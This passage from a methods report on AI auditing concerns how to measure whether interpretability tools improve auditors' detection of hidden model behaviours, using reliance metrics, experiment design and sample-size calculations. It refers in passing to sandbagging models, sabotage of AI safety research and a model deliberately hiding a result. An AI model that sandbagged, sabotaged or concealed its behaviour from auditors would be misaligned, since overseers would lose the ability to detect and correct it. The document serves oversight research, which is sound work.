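Both rates leave out cases where the evaluator's first answer and the tool agree. In those cases, an evaluator who keeps the answer could be relying on their own judgment or on the tool.

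Take 100 yes-or-no items. The evaluator is right on 60 of them alone, and the tool on 70.

| First answer | Tool | Items | What the evaluator does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | Keeps the answer | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm on 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

RAIR is 24/30, or 0.8, and RSR is 8/20, or 0.4. Accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, but always following the tool would have given 70%. The evaluator's own judgement therefore added only 2 points, even though the 12-point gain seems to show a competent evaluator as well as a successful tool. Keeping correct answers when the tool was wrong saved 8 items, and rejecting the tool's correct advice lost 6.

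The rates also show how the uplift would change with a different tool. Let $a$ be the share of items on which only the tool is right and $b$ the share on which only the evaluator is right. If the evaluator keeps every answer that the tool confirms, then

$$U = a \times \text{RAIR} - b \times (1 - \text{RSR}).$$

Here that is 0.30 × 0.8 − 0.20 × 0.6, or 12 points. Now suppose the tool is right on only half the items, with $a$ = 0.25 and $b$ = 0.35. An evaluator who relied on it at the same rates would lose a point by using it. Real evaluators might notice the decline and trust the tool less, but the calculation shows how much the 12-point gain depended on the tool's accuracy.

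Neither rate means much alone. Someone who always follows the tool has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores it has the reverse. Someone who follows it on a random 72% of disagreements has 0.72 and 0.28. The two rates add up to 1 for all three of these people, none of whom can tell good output from bad. A useful summary is therefore how much more often the evaluator switches when the tool is right than when it is wrong. Call this selectivity:

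$$\text{selectivity} = \text{RAIR} - (1 - \text{RSR}) = \text{RAIR} + \text{RSR} - 1.$$

The evaluator in the table switches to the tool's answer in 80% of disagreements where the tool is right and 60% where it is wrong, so selectivity is 20 points. The evaluator could show this selectivity without reading the tool's output critically. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so an evaluator who switches whenever unsure will show some selectivity without examining the output.

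### What explanations do to reliance

Most of the available measurements come from people who received an AI's answer, with or without an explanation. Their task was simpler than auditing a model with an SAE or an NLA, but the results show how people treat extra information about a model.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After judging each review alone, everyone saw a classifier's answer, and half also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had 274 people name the bird species in 12 photographs. Participants saw an AI's suggestion alone, with the important pixels highlighted, with two similar training images, or with highlighted versions of those images.

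| Study | Help given | RAIR | RSR | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1 |
| | Answer and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 8 |
| Casolin and colleagues | Answer only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 30 |
| | Answer and highlighted pixels | 33.1% | 83.7% | 17 |
| | Answer and similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 28 |
| | Answer and highlighted similar images | 50.4% | 72.7% | 23 |

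On the hotel reviews, highlighting raised RAIR by 9 points, which is borderline evidence (p = 0.05), and did not change RSR significantly. The answer-only group showed little selectivity, switching to the classifier's answer in 30% of disagreements when the classifier was right and 28% when it was wrong. This suggests that the group's high RSR came mostly from seldom changing any answer, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The task was also very hard, and only 55.5% of the group's first answers were right.

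In the bird experiment, people who saw similar images accepted more suggestions, both good and bad, a pattern that should worry designers of oversight tools. RAIR was higher in the two groups that saw similar images than in the group that saw highlighted pixels, and their RSR was lower than in the group that saw no explanation. This barely showed in final accuracy, which was between 63% and 67% in all four groups. Buçinca and colleagues had found the reverse with meals, where examples helped people reject wrong advice, so the effect of an explanation style seems to vary.

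In a second task, participants in the bird experiment predicted what the AI would suggest. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people shown similar images predicted its suggestion correctly 34 percentage points more often than people shown highlighted pixels. They were still no better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions.

These rates are noisier than one would expect from the number of participants. The AI was right on 7 photographs and people got about 60% right alone, so each person's RAIR is based on roughly three photographs. Casolin and colleagues average the rates over participants, because pooling all the cases gives extra weight to people who make more initial mistakes. However, some participants have no eligible cases, and the researchers assigned them a rate of 50%, which moves the averages towards 50%.

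*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an interpretability tool, a display of the intermediate assessments behind an AI's answer. The experiment asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI based its overall assessment on photographs and technical specifications, and half the participants also saw its separate assessment from each source.

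| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |

These are not RAIR and RSR, because nobody answered before seeing the AI's verdict, and some of the people who "followed" the AI would have agreed with it anyway. Still, with the extra detail, people followed right verdicts 5 points more often and wrong ones 6 points more often, so the detail made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to catch. The change occurred only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or not the two verdicts matched, which means a match was no reason to trust the AI more.

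Average accuracy still rose by about 2 points, because the AI's verdicts were right three-quarters of the time. If the AI had been right half the time, the same two shifts would have lowered accuracy by about half a point. Every group scored below the 75% they would have reached by always copying the AI, so judged by accuracy alone, complete deference would have been better than using the display.

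An auditor could easily put too much trust in agreement between an NLA and an activation oracle that both read the same activation. Both tools may have made the same error, so their agreement is reassuring only if researchers have checked that the tools tend to be right when they agree.

Results across the wider literature are mixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review, various interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

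How people use the material they are given may matter more than whether they have it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a fact-checking study in which people could consult both the evidence for an AI's verdict and its explanation. People who used the evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used the explanations reported relying on it more. Checking the evidence may have made people more sceptical, or people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to check it. Self-reported reliance also does not show whether the scepticism was justified.

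In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people probe a shopping assistant for failures, with and without AI help. Their attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time without help and 14.2% with it. The help included a detector that flagged possible failures in the assistant's replies, and the auditors often accepted its assessments with little change. They may have been deferring to the detector, or it may usually have been right. To find out, researchers would need an independent verdict on each reply and enough replies that the detector got wrong.

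### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

RAIR and RSR are scored by whether the tool turned out to be right, which evaluators could not know at the time. If a tool is right nine times out of ten in a recognisable kind of case, it is sensible to follow it every time, including the time it is wrong. A perfectly rational evaluator may therefore have an RSR well below 1. Both rates also count every mistake equally, including close calls where either choice was reasonable.

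Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare evaluators with an ideal decision-maker instead. The method uses four scores:

- $R_\varnothing$ is the baseline, the better of always trusting one's first answer and always trusting the tool.
- $B$ is the score that the actual evaluator achieves.
- $R^m$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the tool as often as the actual evaluator does, but on the best-chosen cases.
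- $R$ is the score of an ideal evaluator who sees the same information and picks the more probable answer each time.

The shortfall $R - B$ then splits into two parts, each expressed as a share of the possible gain over the baseline:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}.$$

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it on the wrong cases.

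The evaluator and the tool disagree on 50 of the 100 items, and the evaluator follows the tool on 36 of those (the 24 good switches and 12 bad ones). Suppose a careful reader could sort the 50 disagreements into 30 items on which the tool is right 80% of the time and 20 on which it is right only 30% of the time.

| Evaluator | Items right |
|---|---|
| Always follows the tool ($R_\varnothing$) | 70 |
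| The actual evaluator ($B$) | 72 |
| Follows the tool on 36 well-chosen disagreements ($R^m$) | 75.6 |
| Ideal: follows it on the group of 30 only ($R$) | 78 |

The possible gain over copying is 8 items, of which the evaluator achieved 2, or 25%. The evaluator lost 2.4 items by following the tool 6 more times than it should have, a reliance loss of 30%, and 3.6 by choosing the wrong occasions to follow it, a discrimination loss of 45%. The ideal evaluator has a RAIR of 0.8, no higher than the actual one, and an RSR of 0.7. An RSR of 0.4 therefore leaves room for improvement, but less than the full distance to 1.

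An evaluator who follows a tool too often may only need to know its error rate, but one who follows it on the wrong cases needs some sign of when it fails. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help, and explanations brought no clear benefit. The original researchers suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of the loss came from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow the AI from cases where they should not, so lowering their general trust in it would not have fixed the main problem.

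Another reanalysis, of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal evaluator would have done little better than by copying it. Researchers can check for this problem in pilot data. If $R$ is barely above $R_\varnothing$, the study can detect almost no benefit from good judgement.

The main difficulty is estimating $R$. Real cases are nearly all different, so the data don't show how often the tool is right in cases just like a given one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating every outcome as predictable, which would put the ideal evaluator at 90 for the 100 items. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group.

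The framework needs to change for white-box tools so that the ideal evaluator sees the tool's output as well as the transcript. Otherwise, the benchmark will be too low. Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation only reworks the case and the AI's answer, so it adds nothing for an ideal evaluator who already has both. But an NLA's description comes from activations, which that evaluator does not have, so it may contain new information.

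### From advice to evidence

To calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR), researchers need to know whether the evaluator's answer matches the advisor's. Most interpretability tools give evidence rather than an answer, so researchers first have to establish which answer each output supports. For example, an SAE might show that a feature for arithmetic was active, and the evaluator has to decide what that implies about deception.

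Independent judges can do this, provided they do not know the right answer or what the evaluator decided:

1. The researchers fix the possible verdicts for each case. For the transcript with the rigged calculator, these might be "hid the result on purpose" and "trusted its own arithmetic".
2. At least two judges read a short, neutral description of the case and everything the tool showed the evaluator.
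3. Each judge marks the verdict that the output supports, or marks "neither".
4. The researchers measure how well the judges agree, then count the tool as right when the supported verdict is the true one.

A description about keeping the user unaware would support the first verdict, and one about recalling an earlier answer would support the second. One that only mentions a maths problem supports neither. Judges should not read the full transcript, because their opinion of the case could influence how they interpret the tool's output. If evaluators choose what to ask the tool, each sees different output, and the judges have to code each session separately.

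Researchers should report outputs that support neither verdict in a separate row. With many tools, these neutral outputs may be the majority, and evaluators still react to them. In the CHIVE experiment, when an output didn't mention a cause, the evaluator seems to have taken that as evidence against the cause. Researchers should count how often evaluators change their verdicts after a neutral output, and in which direction.

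This coding records which verdict an output supports. RAIR and RSR then measure whether evaluators follow the output when it supports the correct verdict and reject it when it doesn't. Researchers have to test the output's accuracy separately, because a false description can support the correct verdict and a true one can mislead.

#### Planting wrong outputs

RSR depends on cases where the evaluator was right and the tool was wrong, which are rare when the tool is accurate. If the tool is right on 90% of cases and the evaluator on 60%, and their errors are unrelated, only 6 cases in 100 qualify. Schemmer and colleagues got more of these cases by choosing reviews so that half of their classifier's answers were wrong, although its overall accuracy was 86%. They also gave no feedback after two practice reviews and did not reveal the classifier's accuracy, so that participants would not learn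 to distrust it.

Researchers can also plant errors in a tool's output. They might rewrite an NLA's description to suggest concealment where there was none, or replace an SAE's strongest features with ones whose labels point to the wrong verdict. Unlike the shuffled output of a sham tool, a planted error supports a specific wrong answer that the researchers know in advance, so it tests deference directly.

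Planted errors should be realistic enough that judges shown a mix of real and planted outputs cannot tell which are planted, and they should clearly support the intended wrong verdict. Even then, they may be easier to catch than a tool's own mistakes. In one CHIVE case, the NLA's references to famous streamers misled the evaluator because they were nearly right. A study should therefore also include some of the tool's own mistakes, taken from cases where the correct answer is known and the tool's output supported a wrong one.

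Too many planted errors will change the behaviour the study is trying to measure, since evaluators who notice them will trust everything less. One solution is to plant errors in perhaps a tenth of the cases and give some evaluators only real outputs. If those evaluators follow real outputs more often than the others do, the planted errors have reduced trust in the real outputs. Researchers should measure oversight uplift in the group that saw only real outputs, because an auditor using the actual tool would not face planted errors. Participants should know from the start that some outputs may be wrong, and learn afterwards which ones the researchers altered.

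#### Recording confidence

Yes-or-no verdicts don't capture many of a tool's effects. In the CHIVE case about the tabloid headline, the tool lowered the evaluator's probability that an edit would matter from 0.34 to 0.20, moving it further from the truth. The evaluator's verdict was "no effect" both times, so neither RAIR nor RSR would change.

Evaluators should give a probability for each possible verdict before and after they see the tool's output. Researchers can then average the change in the probability given to the true verdict, separately for right and wrong outputs. If right outputs raise it by 15 points and wrong ones lower it by 14, the evaluator is following the tool almost as much when it is wrong as when it is right.

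Measuring confidence also shows how the tool affects the evaluator when the two agree, a case that RAIR and RSR exclude. On 10 of the 100 items, both give the same wrong answer. The evaluator's accuracy on these items cannot fall, but their confidence may go from doubt to certainty.

### What a first judgement changes

Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice affects their final answer. Schemmer and colleagues point out that participants have already worked through the case by then and may stick to their first answer. This could partly explain why their participants corrected so few wrong answers. In the apartment-pricing experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's formula corrected its errors less, but this effect disappeared when people set a price before learning about the model.

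In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the AI at closer to the right rate. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

An uplift study can estimate how making a first judgement without the tool affects final accuracy by adding a group that sees the tool immediately and comparing the two groups. Evaluators in the no-tool arm should also answer twice. If they correct 10% of their wrong answers without the tool, the tool accounts for at most 20 points of a 30% RAIR.

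AI evaluators offer a cleaner solution. Researchers can estimate a model's first answer by running it on the same case many times without the tool, then run a fresh copy with the tool, so that no earlier answer biases it. But the model's answers vary from run to run, so a difference between one run with the tool and one without it may not be caused by the tool. For people, Schemmer and colleagues suggest the rougher method of predicting the first answer from a model of how others solved the task alone.

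Asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice is also a way to reduce deference. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that make people think before they accept advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes three versions tested in an earlier experiment: showing the advice only on request, asking for a decision first, and making people wait for the advice. The experiment found that these methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

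Cognitive forcing takes more effort, as Mishra and colleagues note, and an auditor with thousands of transcripts cannot judge each one twice. It may also make people reject good advice. If it raised RSR from 0.4 to 0.6 in the 100-item example and lowered RAIR from 0.8 to 0.7, final accuracy would rise from 72% to 73%. With a better tool, where only the tool is right on 35 items and only the evaluator is right on 10, the same changes would lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. An overseer might still accept that loss if the tool's errors are the ones an adversary would exploit.

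Teaching people to judge their own ability can improve or worsen their reliance on AI. In a study by He and colleagues, some of the 249 participants received a tutorial with feedback on their mistakes in logic questions. The tutorial helped participants who had overestimated their performance rely on the AI more appropriately. Those who had underestimated their performance relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial and performed worse, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI.

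Raising the stakes does not reliably help either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge hotel reviews with an AI that was wrong half the time. When participants lost money for each wrong answer, RSR fell by 6% among those who saw only the AI's answer and by 8% among those who also saw a ChatGPT explanation. A 30-second limit for earning the bonus lowered both RAIR and RSR in the ChatGPT group, even though people took only about 20 seconds on average. Pay and deadlines therefore need to be the same in every arm and close to those of a real audit.

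If a study also requires evaluators to commit to a verdict before they open the tool, the measured RSR reflects both the tool and that rule. A company that adopts the tool without the rule should expect more deference than the study found.

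## Choosing evaluators, assigning conditions and sizing the study

Recording a first verdict, a final verdict and a confidence level for every case requires many judgements from evaluators. If people will use the tool, they are the natural evaluators. But qualified auditors are scarce and, as in auditing games, can investigate each model only once, whereas researchers can cheaply rerun an AI agent with and without the tool.

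### People and AI agents as evaluators

An agent's results depend on its prompt, its scaffold (the software that connects it to its tools) and its underlying model. In the CHIVE experiment, for example, the NLA clearly hurt only Gemini. A thousand runs of one agent give a precise estimate of how much a tool helps that agent, but little evidence about how much it helps others. Researchers who want to make a general claim need to test several agents and should report the uplift for each.

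Human studies have a similar problem, because the participants may not resemble the people who will use the tool. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who run human uplift studies, most of them randomised trials of whether access to a language model makes people better at a task. One had studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A study of students using an SAE would similarly leave doubt about whether its results hold for professional auditors. Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion to pilot tasks on AI agents, which can expose a badly designed task before researchers pay people to attempt it.

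People and agents are hard to compare directly because their working conditions can differ. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, the human auditors received two AI-written audits of each case, could run experiments to test their suspicions, and learned the right answer after each case. The AI auditors had none of this, but some were newer than any model the people could use. The paper therefore describes its result as a comparison of whole auditing set-ups, and the result cannot show whether people or models are better at auditing.

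An uplift study can avoid this difficulty by giving each kind of evaluator its own no-tool arm and comparing the two uplifts instead of the raw scores. However, detecting a 10-point difference between two uplifts takes about four times as many judgements as detecting one 10-point uplift.

### Who gets the tool, and on which cases

In a between-subject design, each evaluator works either with the tool or without it. Nothing learned from the tool can affect the no-tool scores, but differences in skill between the two groups add noise. In a within-subject design, each evaluator works in both conditions, which removes much of that noise. But people get better with practice, and they may use what they learned from the tool when working without it.

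Park and colleagues used a within-subject design to study 71 people attacking a shopping assistant. To balance the effect of practice, 35 people worked without AI help first and 36 worked with it first. In the assisted condition, people could still write their own attack messages, and 12.9% of those succeeded, compared with 4.4% of messages in the unassisted condition. People may have learned tactics from the AI's suggestions, although those who chose to write their own messages may also have been better attackers.

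Balancing the order does not remove this kind of carry-over. Suppose a tool adds 10 points, and people who use it first keep 6 of them after they lose it. Half of the no-tool scores are then 6 points too high, so the measured uplift is 7 points instead of 10. Comparing only the first sessions would remove the bias but turn the study into a between-subject one with half the data.

A crossed design also balances the cases, so that easy ones do not end up mostly in one arm. Radiologists have long experience with this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged two sets of scans, one set with AI and the other without. At least four weeks later they judged both sets again with the conditions swapped. A gap of a month may be enough to forget a scan, but probably not to forget that a model adds chocolate to every recipe.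 In an audit, it is safer for each person to see each case only once:

| Evaluators | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Case set A, no tool | Case set B, tool |
| Group 2 | Case set B, no tool | Case set A, tool |
| Group 3 | Case set A, tool | Case set B, no tool |
| Group 4 | Case set B, tool | Case set A, no tool |

If carry-over is the main worry, researchers can use only groups 1 and 2, where the no-tool half comes first. The radiologists in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* always worked without AI first for this reason. With this fixed order, any benefit of practice will look like a benefit of the tool, so the study needs another group that works without the tool in both halves.

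None of this applies to agents that start each run afresh. They can judge every case in both arms, in any order.

### What can go wrong during the study

Paskov and colleagues grouped the experts' difficulties into nine problems and collected remedies for them. Five directly concern how a study assigns and delivers an interpretability tool. The middle column shows how each of the five applies to audits.

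| Problem | How it could arise in an audit study | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear control condition | The no-tool auditors may or may not have an AI assistant | State which existing tools and working methods the control group has |
| Uneven skill with AI | Some auditors have used an SAE before and others have not | Measure experience, balance it between arms, give introductory training |
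| A model that changes mid-study | A provider updates the model that labels the SAE's features | Obtain fixed versions for the whole study |
| Contamination | A no-tool auditor gets results from a colleague who has the tool | Monitor use, separate the groups, restrict devices, let people admit violations without penalty |
| Failed blinding | Auditors know they have the tool and expect to do better | Hide the arm from graders and analysts |

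If only the tool group trains for an hour on practice models, it learns what planted behaviours tend to look like as well as how to use the tool. The no-tool group should therefore spend an hour on the same models, practising ordinary questioning.

A short time limit can hide the benefit of a tool that takes a while to use. Park and colleagues allowed 12 minutes per condition, and a newcomer to SAEs might spend that long learning to read the output. In the research-sabotage study, auditors reported their suspicions after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. If auditors in both arms of an uplift study did the same, researchers could see whether the tool helps early, late or not at all, without guessing the right limit beforehand.

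Changing the model or the instructions mid-study does less harm if both arms change at the same time. The result is then an average over the two versions. If one arm changes first, the effect of the change can't be separated from the effect of the tool. The sabotage study changed its protocol after the first 11 of its 104 audits. When the researchers repeated the analysis without those 11, the AUROC moved only from 0.588 to 0.583, so the change mattered little there.

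Graders are easier to blind than auditors, but a report that quotes SAE features reveals which condition it came from unless someone removes those references before grading. The people using the tool should also not know the answer, because once they do, it is hard to judge how a feature label would have looked to someone who didn't. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs on their sandbagging models only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They found some suggestive features but remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the original investigators.

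People may also avoid the no-tool arm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it studied whether AI speeds up programmers. Developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was unreliable and probably too low. Randomising developers instead of tasks would reduce this selection, but more people might then refuse to take part. In an audit study, researchers can at least assign the cases themselves.

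### How many trials

Suppose evaluators find a planted behaviour in 35% of investigations without a tool, and researchers want to detect a rise to 45%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a significant result when the tool has no effect, and want an 80% chance of one when the rise is real (80% power). If every investigation is independent, the number needed in each arm is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.2275+0.2475}{0.10^2} \approx 373.$$

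Human studies rarely reach this size. The studies that the experts discussed with Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants. If a study of that size had two equal arms and recorded one success or failure per person, it could reliably detect only a rise in the success rate of at least about 26 percentage points.

Agents make 373 investigations affordable, but repeated investigations of one target model are not independent. If the model confesses readily, most runs succeed, and if it hides its behaviour well, most fail. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between models. With $m$ runs per model, the required number of runs grows by the design effect:

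$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 16 runs per model, as in AuditBench, and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3, or 5.5. Each arm then needs about 2,050 runs on about 128 models. If the arms use different models, the whole study needs about 256 models.

| Runs per model | Design effect | Runs per arm | Models per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 373 | 373 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 709 | 177 |
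| 16 | 5.5 | 2,050 | 128 |
| 64 | 19.9 | 7,420 | 116 |

Going from 16 runs to 64 costs more than three times as much and reduces the number of models needed per arm by only 12. Each arm would need at least about 112 models regardless of the number of runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about agent benchmarks. In their example, 100 questions with 4 runs each gave a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

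The number of models needed depends heavily on $\rho$, and 0.3 may be optimistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the agent and question difficulty. At 0.77, the example would need about 290 models per arm. These figures come from question answering, so researchers planning an audit study should estimate $\rho$ from a pilot on their own kind of model.

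Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well such planning works on real evaluations. One test used maths problems generated from templates by changing the details. The standard deviation of a model's score between samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from only 10. A pilot on other questions typically predicted this increase closely if the calculation reflected how the researcher drew the sample. The simple design effect underestimated the increase by 13% to 21%.

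AuditBench's 56 models share 14 planted behaviours, which can act like templates. If versions of one behaviour are about equally easy to find, the benchmark provides much less independent evidence than 56 unrelated models would. With so few groups, even the usual corrections are inadequate. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, and with 10 templates the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Adding new behaviours would help more than adding versions of the existing ones.

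### Testing both arms on the same models

Researchers can cut these numbers sharply by running every target model in both arms. Some models are easier than others, but subtracting each model's no-tool score from its tool score cancels that difference. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) explains the calculation for hospital trials in which each intensive care unit uses one treatment and then the other. One of its examples needs 27 units with this design and 196 if each unit uses a single treatment.

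The design effect gains a third term:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho - m\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the correlation between a run with the tool and a run without it on the same model. When $\eta$ is 0.24, the factor falls from 5.5 to 1.66. After a correction that adds two models, the study needs about 41 models in total, each with 16 runs per arm.

Rearranging the expression shows what is left:

$$(1-\rho) + m(\rho-\eta).$$

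The term $1-\rho$ is the randomness of individual runs, which averages out with more runs. The term $m(\rho-\eta)$ exists because the tool helps more on some models than on others. Neither subtraction nor more runs on the same models can remove that variation.

The next table keeps $\rho$ at 0.3 and the average benefit at 10 points. The middle column converts $\eta$ to the standard deviation of the tool's true effect across models.

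| $\eta$ | Spread of the tool's effect between models | Models needed, each in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 points | 19 |
| 0.24 | 17 points | 41 |
| 0.15 | 27 points | 75 |
| 0 | 38 points | 131 |

The 0.24 comes from a suggestion, cited by Arnup and colleagues, to set $\eta$ at 0.8 of $\rho$ when no better estimate exists. The 0.15 comes from another suggestion, to set it at half of $\rho$. Both come from clinical trials, where the remaining variation reflects changes in a hospital over time, so they are only a starting point for audits. The middle column gives a better check. A spread of 17 points around an average gain of 10 would mean that the tool makes evaluators worse on roughly a quarter of models. That is plausible, given how differently the white-box tools performed on AuditBench's easy and hard models, and a cautious plan would allow for a larger spread.

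Human evaluators differ from one another, which adds variation to the results. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most power formulas do not cover studies in which a sample of people judges a sample of items. For reaction-time experiments, they recommend 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people and 40 items. For verdicts, it is better to simulate the planned study many times, with plausible variation between people and between cases, and count how often it detects the uplift.

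The sabotage study shows how much this variation matters. Its human AUROC of 0.59 came from 104 audits. If those audits were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.70. The researchers resampled both auditors and experiments, and got an interval of 0.37 to 0.77.

### What to fix in advance

Researchers running an uplift study have many chances to choose whatever makes the tool look good. They can guard against this by publishing their main choices before collecting data, which is called preregistration.

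The plan should name one main outcome. In an auditing game, for example, success could mean that the agent's top guess is right or that at least one of its ten guesses is right, and a tool may improve only one of these measures. The plan should also state the smallest uplift worth having, because it is hard to choose that number honestly after seeing the results.

The study also needs a stopping rule. With agents, researchers may be tempted to run another batch whenever the result is almost significant. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, a useless tool will appear to work about 14% of the time instead of 5%. They can fix the number of runs in advance, or use a sequential method that sets a stricter significance threshold for each test.

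Prompts and tool settings need a separate tuning set. The sabotage study developed its AI auditors' prompts on cases from four of the ten experiments, then later repeated the comparison without those four and got broadly the same result. Keeping the tuning cases out of the main result from the start is cleaner. *ObserverBench (2026)*, a benchmark for estimates drawn from models' internals, fits a detector on one set of data, chooses its settings on another and scores a locked test set once. It labels any later check as made after the outcome was known. The no-tool arm should get as much tuning as the tool arm, since otherwise the uplift may only reflect a better prompt.

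The tuning and test sets must also have no underlying questions or behaviours in common. Qiu first separated the pilot from the test data by template, then noticed that templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original questions, and that nearly all of the pilot's questions had reappeared in the test data. An audit study could make the same mistake by tuning on one version of a planted behaviour and testing on another, so it should split the models by behaviour.

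Finally, the plan should set out the analysis, including which runs to exclude, how to treat failed runs and how to account for repeated runs on one model. If a study compares 12 useless tools with the same baseline, and the comparisons are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 12. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation (2026)* includes this kind of correction in its reporting checklist, along with the smallest difference the study could detect and the raw result for every item, so that others can redo the analysis.

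### Reading a null result

A statistically non-significant result does not show that a tool has no effect. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a real effect can also produce such a result when the study is small or the data are noisy. METR estimated that AI cut task time by 4% for its newly recruited developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Even without the selection problem, that interval would be compatible with either a useful tool or a harmful one.

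The interval becomes informative when researchers compare it with the smallest benefit worth having. For example, a company might adopt an interpretability tool only if it raised accuracy by at least 5 points. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting bounds in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest, then testing whether the data rule out effects beyond them.

| Estimated uplift | 95% interval | Reading |
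|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 to +4 | Any benefit is too small to matter |
| +1 | −8 to +10 | The study cannot tell |
| +3 | +1 to +4.5 | A real benefit, but too small to matter |
| +8 | +2 to +14 | A real benefit that may or may not be large enough |
| +10 | +6 to +14 | A benefit worth having |

The first two results have the same estimate and neither is significant, but only the first is a reason to drop the tool. Differences in AUROC can be read the same way, as *Ready to ROC?* describes. In the CHIVE experiment, for instance, every interval for the tool settings included zero, but the evidence against the tools is that the intervals extended only slightly above zero.

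Ruling out a small benefit takes a larger study than finding a big one. If a tool has no effect and the success rate is 35% in both arms, researchers need about 1,430 independent investigations per arm for an 80% chance that the upper end of the interval falls below 5 points. That is nearly four times the 373 needed to detect a 10-point rise. With 16 runs per arm on each model and the same correlations as before (0.3 and 0.24), the study needs about 150 target models. If only 50 are available, researchers can calculate beforehand what size of benefit the study could detect or rule out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* suggests using that calculation to decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

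Even a narrow interval around zero describes only the average uplift across the models tested, and gains on some models can cancel losses on others. Researchers should therefore plot the uplift for each model and name in advance any types of model on which they expect the tool to work.
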